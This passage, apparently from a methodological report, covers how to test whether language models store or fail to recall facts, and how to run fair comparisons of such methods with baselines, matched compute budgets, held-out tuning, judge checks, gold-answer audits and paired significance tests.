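Reverse questions are harder because training text usually presents a fact in one order. A model that links the band Love and Money to Bobby Paterson may still fail to name the band when asked about Paterson. Calderon and colleagues found that this difficulty largely disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for 9 of the 13 models. They conclude that the models store the link in both directions but can't always recall it.

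Multiple choice is weak support for that conclusion, because a model can reach the answer by elimination. For example, the reverse question about Paterson mentions former members of Friends Again, so a model can rule out "Friends Again", which is one of the wrong options. In Xia's word test, when the right word was missing from the options, models chose a decoy that fitted the definition 28% to 41% of the time. This suggests that models recognize answers partly by picking the best fit. The recovery of 73% of GPT-5's reverse failures is better evidence, since the model had to produce the name itself.

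Asking in both directions is useful mainly to someone who already has the correct answer, such as a tester checking a model after unlearning. An ordinary user who wants the bassist's name can't ask the reverse question, because it contains the name.

A model may answer reliably in one language and erratically in another. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, studied this with questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly in Hindi that the organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, but often got the year wrong in Hebrew. In one test at the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7 with a spread of about 8 years, while at temperature zero it always answered 1986. Repeated sampling therefore revealed approximate knowledge of the year that the single most probable answer did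 not show.

Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question in each language from five models. As they averaged over more answers, the results in the two languages converged, and for about 90% of the questions the remaining difference was no larger than that between differently worded correct answers. This suggests that extra samples are more useful in a model's weaker language if it answers consistently in the stronger one, though answers that agree across languages can still be wrong. Showing the models each question with five translations raised the share of cases answered correctly in both languages from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

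A model doesn't always recall a fact best in the language in which people wrote about it. On regional questions, Romanou and colleagues found that all four frontier models did better in the original language, by 4 to 10 points, while 18 of 20 open models did better in English. Both languages are therefore worth trying. But each model answered each question only once per language, so when it was right in just one language, some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses.

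Language also affects whether a model attempts an answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one "I don't know" or similar reply on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. Drawing more samples adds little information if many of them are refusals, so the tester should count refusals separately in each language.

### An experiment that would decide between them

The most direct way to tell missing facts from facts a model fails to recall would be to apply Calderon's encoding test to Aijaz's facts, each of which already comes with a sentence of evidence from a Wikipedia article. For facts that a model missed in all eight samples, a tester could give the model the Arabic article up to the answer and have it continue the text without reasoning. The article should be in Arabic because the fact most likely appeared in the model's training data in that language. Running the same test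 on a frontier model, and testing the open models on WikiProfile, would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the facts.

The model may infer some answers from the passage instead of recalling them, so the test needs a control. The tester can use Arabic passages about events after the model's training ended, matched for length and type of answer. If the model completes 40% of the passages for its unknown facts and 10% of those about later events, the correction for guessing gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), so about a third of the unknown facts would be stored. If it completes 10% of both, there is no sign that any are stored.

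The results would be easier to interpret for a model with public training data. *MAPLE* (2026) confirms that every fact in its benchmark has a supporting sentence in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, and *LUMOS* counts how often subjects appear in that text. These checks can identify facts missing from the training data, but a model doesn't necessarily store every fact that appears there. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked models during training and found that, between checkpoints, they forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared over 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

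Facts that fail the passage test need one more check, because the passage may be a poor prompt. Sok and colleagues provide a suitable check, which pairs two questions with the same type of answer and gives the model the first token of each answer in turn. For a question about an Olympic host city, these tokens might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London. The model gave both tokens similar probabilities beforehand, so if it knows nothing more about the answer, it should continue both with equal confidence. In four models, the correct first token led to the more confident continuation in 60% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

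This preference is too weak to show whether any single fact is missing, but it can be measured over a few thousand facts. If the model stayed at 50% on Aijaz's unknown facts and did no better on them than on later events in the passage test, it would be right to call most of those unknown facts missing.

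## Running and reporting a fair comparison

A tester with a new method for getting facts out of a model needs to show that it beats simpler methods on the same questions, with the same amount of computation, and by more than chance would explain. Several comparisons in earlier sections did not show this because they left out an obvious baseline or gave one method more computation. These problems are much easier to prevent when planning the comparison than to correct afterwards.

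### Choosing the questions

The best relations, such as spouse and record label, have one right answer among thousands of possible ones. Before running anything, the tester should write down the relations, the number of questions from each and the main measure, because the mix of questions can determine the result. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32.8% of the questions in the original SimpleQA ask for a date. The share is 22% in the paper's corrected subset, according to the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*. A method that gains 10 points on dates and loses 4 on everything else would gain 0.6 points overall on the original set and lose 0.9 on the corrected one.

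Almost any new method looks good if it is tested only on questions that the model got wrong with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding scores zero on these questions by construction, so the comparison includes every wrong answer that the new method corrects but leaves out the right answers that it would make wrong. If the tester chose the questions because one sampled answer was wrong, even a second sample from the same model will seem to help.

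A milder form of this selection affects SimpleQA-Verified, because Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA-Verified than on the original benchmark and Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher.

Public questions may also have entered a model's training data. Epoch AI suspects this of Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA-Verified.

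### The baselines

A gain over one greedy answer has several possible explanations, and each needs its own baseline:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy answers under five wordings | The new method just has a better prompt |
| Plain sampling | More attempts are enough |
| Majority vote over the samples | The model's most frequent answer is already better than its greedy one |
| A request for a list, where many answers are right | The model only needs to see its earlier answers |
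| The commonest answers for the relation | The method guesses well |

If a method adds text before the answer, the comparison should also include a control that adds meaningless text of the same length, as in the filler experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

### Matching the budget

Matching generated tokens, as in the comparison of reasoned and direct answers, leaves out the cost of reading long prompts. If a method generates $G$ tokens and processes $P$ prompt tokens, and a prompt token costs a fraction $r$ of a generated one, the total cost is

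$$C = G + rP.$$

Suppose a method like in-context navigation collects 50 answers of 8 tokens each, using ten prompts that average 300 tokens. It generates 400 tokens and reads 3,000, so with $r = 0.2$ it uses 1,000 units of compute. Plain sampling can process a 30-token prompt once and reuse it, so a fair comparison sets the method's 50 answers against the roughly 124 that plain sampling can generate with the same compute.

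$r$ depends on the hardware and on how much repeated text the software can reuse, so the tester should report the numbers of paths, generated tokens and prompt tokens separately. Generated tokens include reasoning tokens, even if the user never sees them, and tokens produced by any model that helps choose the answer.

Comparing methods at a single budget can mislead, because plain sampling eventually runs out of new answers. When Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each author question from Mistral-7B, the last 200 added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. Plotting each method's results at several budgets shows where this happens.

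### Tuning on separate questions

Choosing a prompt or a temperature by its score on the test questions favors settings that scored well by chance. If nine versions of a method are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the average.

The main official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, wrote it for outside evaluators. The guide builds on a US draft that NIST opened to public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network calls reporting results on the tuning data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using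 2 to 5 questions for a first look, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, with no overlap.

Those shares suit a method with many settings, and the guide presents them as a rule of thumb. With 1,000 questions, they leave only 200 to 300 for the test, which is too few to check several categories. A tester with three or four settings to choose should keep most of the questions for the test. The baselines need the same tuning effort as the new method, or the comparison will partly measure differences in how much work went into the prompts.

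Every method should also give the model the same instruction about guessing. When Epoch AI asked SimpleQA-Verified questions without such an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their single best guess, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%.

### Checking the marker

The tester first has to decide whether marking an answer correct means that it agrees with the gold answer or that it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends stating the choice, and warns that even a capable judge may apply a different standard.

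Haas and colleagues quickly found weak points in a judge's instructions by having the judge grade each response ten times at a temperature of 2, then reading the responses on which its verdicts differed most. These typically involved approximate numbers, extra details or half-refusals. They then added an acceptable range to numerical gold answers and told the judge to count a response as not attempted if it lists several guesses without choosing one. Without that rule, a method that produces lists could get the best score on a test meant for single answers.

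This technique finds unclear instructions but can't estimate the judge's error rate, because it covers only difficult cases. To estimate that rate, people should grade a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from each method, without knowing which method produced them.

### Errors in the gold answers

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the original questions are faulty. A third person answered 1,000 of them, and 5.6% of those answers differed from the agreed ones. About half of the differences came from real problems, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory websites.

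The true rate may be higher. Haas and colleagues had cut the 4,326 original questions to 1,218 before they checked sources, and they then removed 145 of these (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. They had favored questions that models missed, which would raise this share because a right answer is marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong. But OpenAI's estimate of 3% comes to only about 130 questions in the original set, fewer than the 145 removed, so selection can't fully explain the difference. Either OpenAI's estimate was too low or Haas and colleagues applied a stricter standard.

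Removing those questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting numerical ranges raised it to 58.4. This 4.4-point increase is as large as many of the gains that studies attribute to a new method. Haas and colleagues give no error rate for the 1,000 questions in the final version.

Faulty gold answers distort absolute scores more than comparisons, because they usually lower both of the scores being compared. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, removing 125 questions with suspect answers raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed the order of only one pair, which had been tied. The audit that identified these questions relied on a model, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the audit.

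Faulty questions do more damage in studies of facts that a model never gets right, because they make up a larger share of the questions there. The same audit looked at 94 questions that no model had answered correctly and on which at least eight of the twelve models agreed on a different answer. It rejected the official answer to 59 of them.

When models agree on an answer other than the gold answer, that is a reason to check the question by hand, but it doesn't prove the gold answer wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same option and it differed from the gold answer. Of about 1,000 flags checked, 24% were real errors, and in 65% the gold answer was right.

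### A worked comparison on 200 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a new method and a baseline the same 200 questions:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method right | 74 | 18 |
| New method wrong | 6 | 102 |

The new method gets 92 right (46%) and the baseline 80 (40%), a gain of 6 points. The 176 questions on which they agree carry no information about which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 24 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

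$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{6} \binom{24}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.023.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), made for such comparisons, uses it when the methods differ on fewer than 25 questions and a standard approximation otherwise.

The result also needs an error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the difference on each question. Here the differences are +1 for 18 questions, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, which gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions gives −3.7 to 15.7, which includes zero, so the tester would wrongly conclude that there is no evidence of a difference.

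This interval estimates how the methods would perform on similar questions in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, which has a smaller margin of error. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is the right measure for checking whether a model still reveals a fixed list of facts after unlearning.

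Marking errors could easily overturn this result. If the marker wrongly rejected two of the 18 baseline answers, the split becomes 16 to 6 and $p$ rises to 0.052. People should therefore mark all 24 disputed questions by hand and check a sample of the other 176, since a marking error there can hide a difference.

Asking 200 questions in five wordings each produces 1,000 answers per method but still only 200 independent questions. This kind of grouping can matter a lot. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A tester can account for the grouping by averaging the scores within each question first, or by resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That study also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference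 must be noise. A tester can do the same check by running the baseline twice.

Averaging several sampled answers per question also reduces noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

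### Winning on average and losing in a category

If the 200 questions were one of twelve categories, a $p$ of 0.023 would be much weaker evidence. With twelve independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one gives $p$ below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05 / 12 \approx 0.0042$, well below 0.023. To meet this threshold with 24 disputed questions, the new method would have to win 20 to 4.

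Holm's correction, which Chandrahas's library offers, is less strict. It compares the smallest $p$ with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first $p$ that exceeds its threshold. A $p$ of 0.023 would pass only if at least ten other categories had already passed.

By Miller's formula, a tester needs about 255 questions to detect a 6-point gain like this one 80% of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05, and about 445 per category at 0.0042. To use fewer questions, the tester can name one main comparison over all the questions in advance, which needs no correction, and use the category results to suggest further tests.

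The twelve-category study by Peng and colleagues shows why both levels matter. Navigation beat the top 50 tokens in every category except astronomical objects. If each category counts as one observation, navigation's average gain of 7 points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 11, so chance is unlikely to explain the average gain.

Each category has only five prompts, too few for any single category to pass the same kind of test. Even if navigation did better on all five, an exact paired test would give $p = 2/32 \approx 0.06$. The data therefore can't establish that navigation is worse for astronomical objects or better for scientists.

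Comparing several methods also multiplies the number of tests. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After he corrected for testing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. He had only overall scores, so a paired analysis might find fewer non-significant gaps. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits three or more methods in one statistical model that keeps the pairing by question.

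### Which score to report

Someone choosing a system needs to know how accurate the one answer it returns is, with right, wrong and declined answers reported separately, because a combined score can hide large differences. On SimpleQA-Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1 (28.3 and 28.2), a score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions. But Claude attempted 36% of the questions and got 54% of those right, while Gemini attempted 97% and got 29% of those right.

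Pass@k, reported at several values of $k$ and alongside the guessing rate, is the better measure of what a model can produce at all, for example after unlearning. When a question has many correct answers, the equivalent measure is the number of different correct answers found within a given budget.

The ranking score $K$ is the best fit for measuring knowledge that a model encodes but may not express. $K$ is undefined when every candidate answer is right, because there is no wrong answer to rank below them. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of their questions for this reason in *Inside-Out*. The model knows these facts well, so a report should state how many such questions were dropped or score each as 1.

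Some patterns in the results suggest that a gain has a cause other than better recall:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The lead at equal paths disappears at equal tokens | The new method used more computation | Plot both methods over several budgets |
| Accuracy rises, but not among attempted answers | The model declines less often | Ask for a best guess under both methods |
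| Pass@k rises, but one-answer accuracy doesn't | More varied guesses, or right answers that the selection rule misses | Test the samples against other subjects' answers |
| Relations with few possible answers supply most of the gain | The method favours common answers | Compare it with the commonest-answer list |
| The gain shrinks when people do the marking | The new method writes answers in a form the judge prefers | Correct the judge's instructions and mark everything again |
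| The gain appears only on the tuning questions | The settings fit those questions too closely | Report the test result and stop adjusting |
| Two runs of the baseline differ as much as the two methods do | Noise | Add questions, or average more answers to each |
| Several models give the same "wrong" answer | The gold answer may be faulty | Check the sources by hand |
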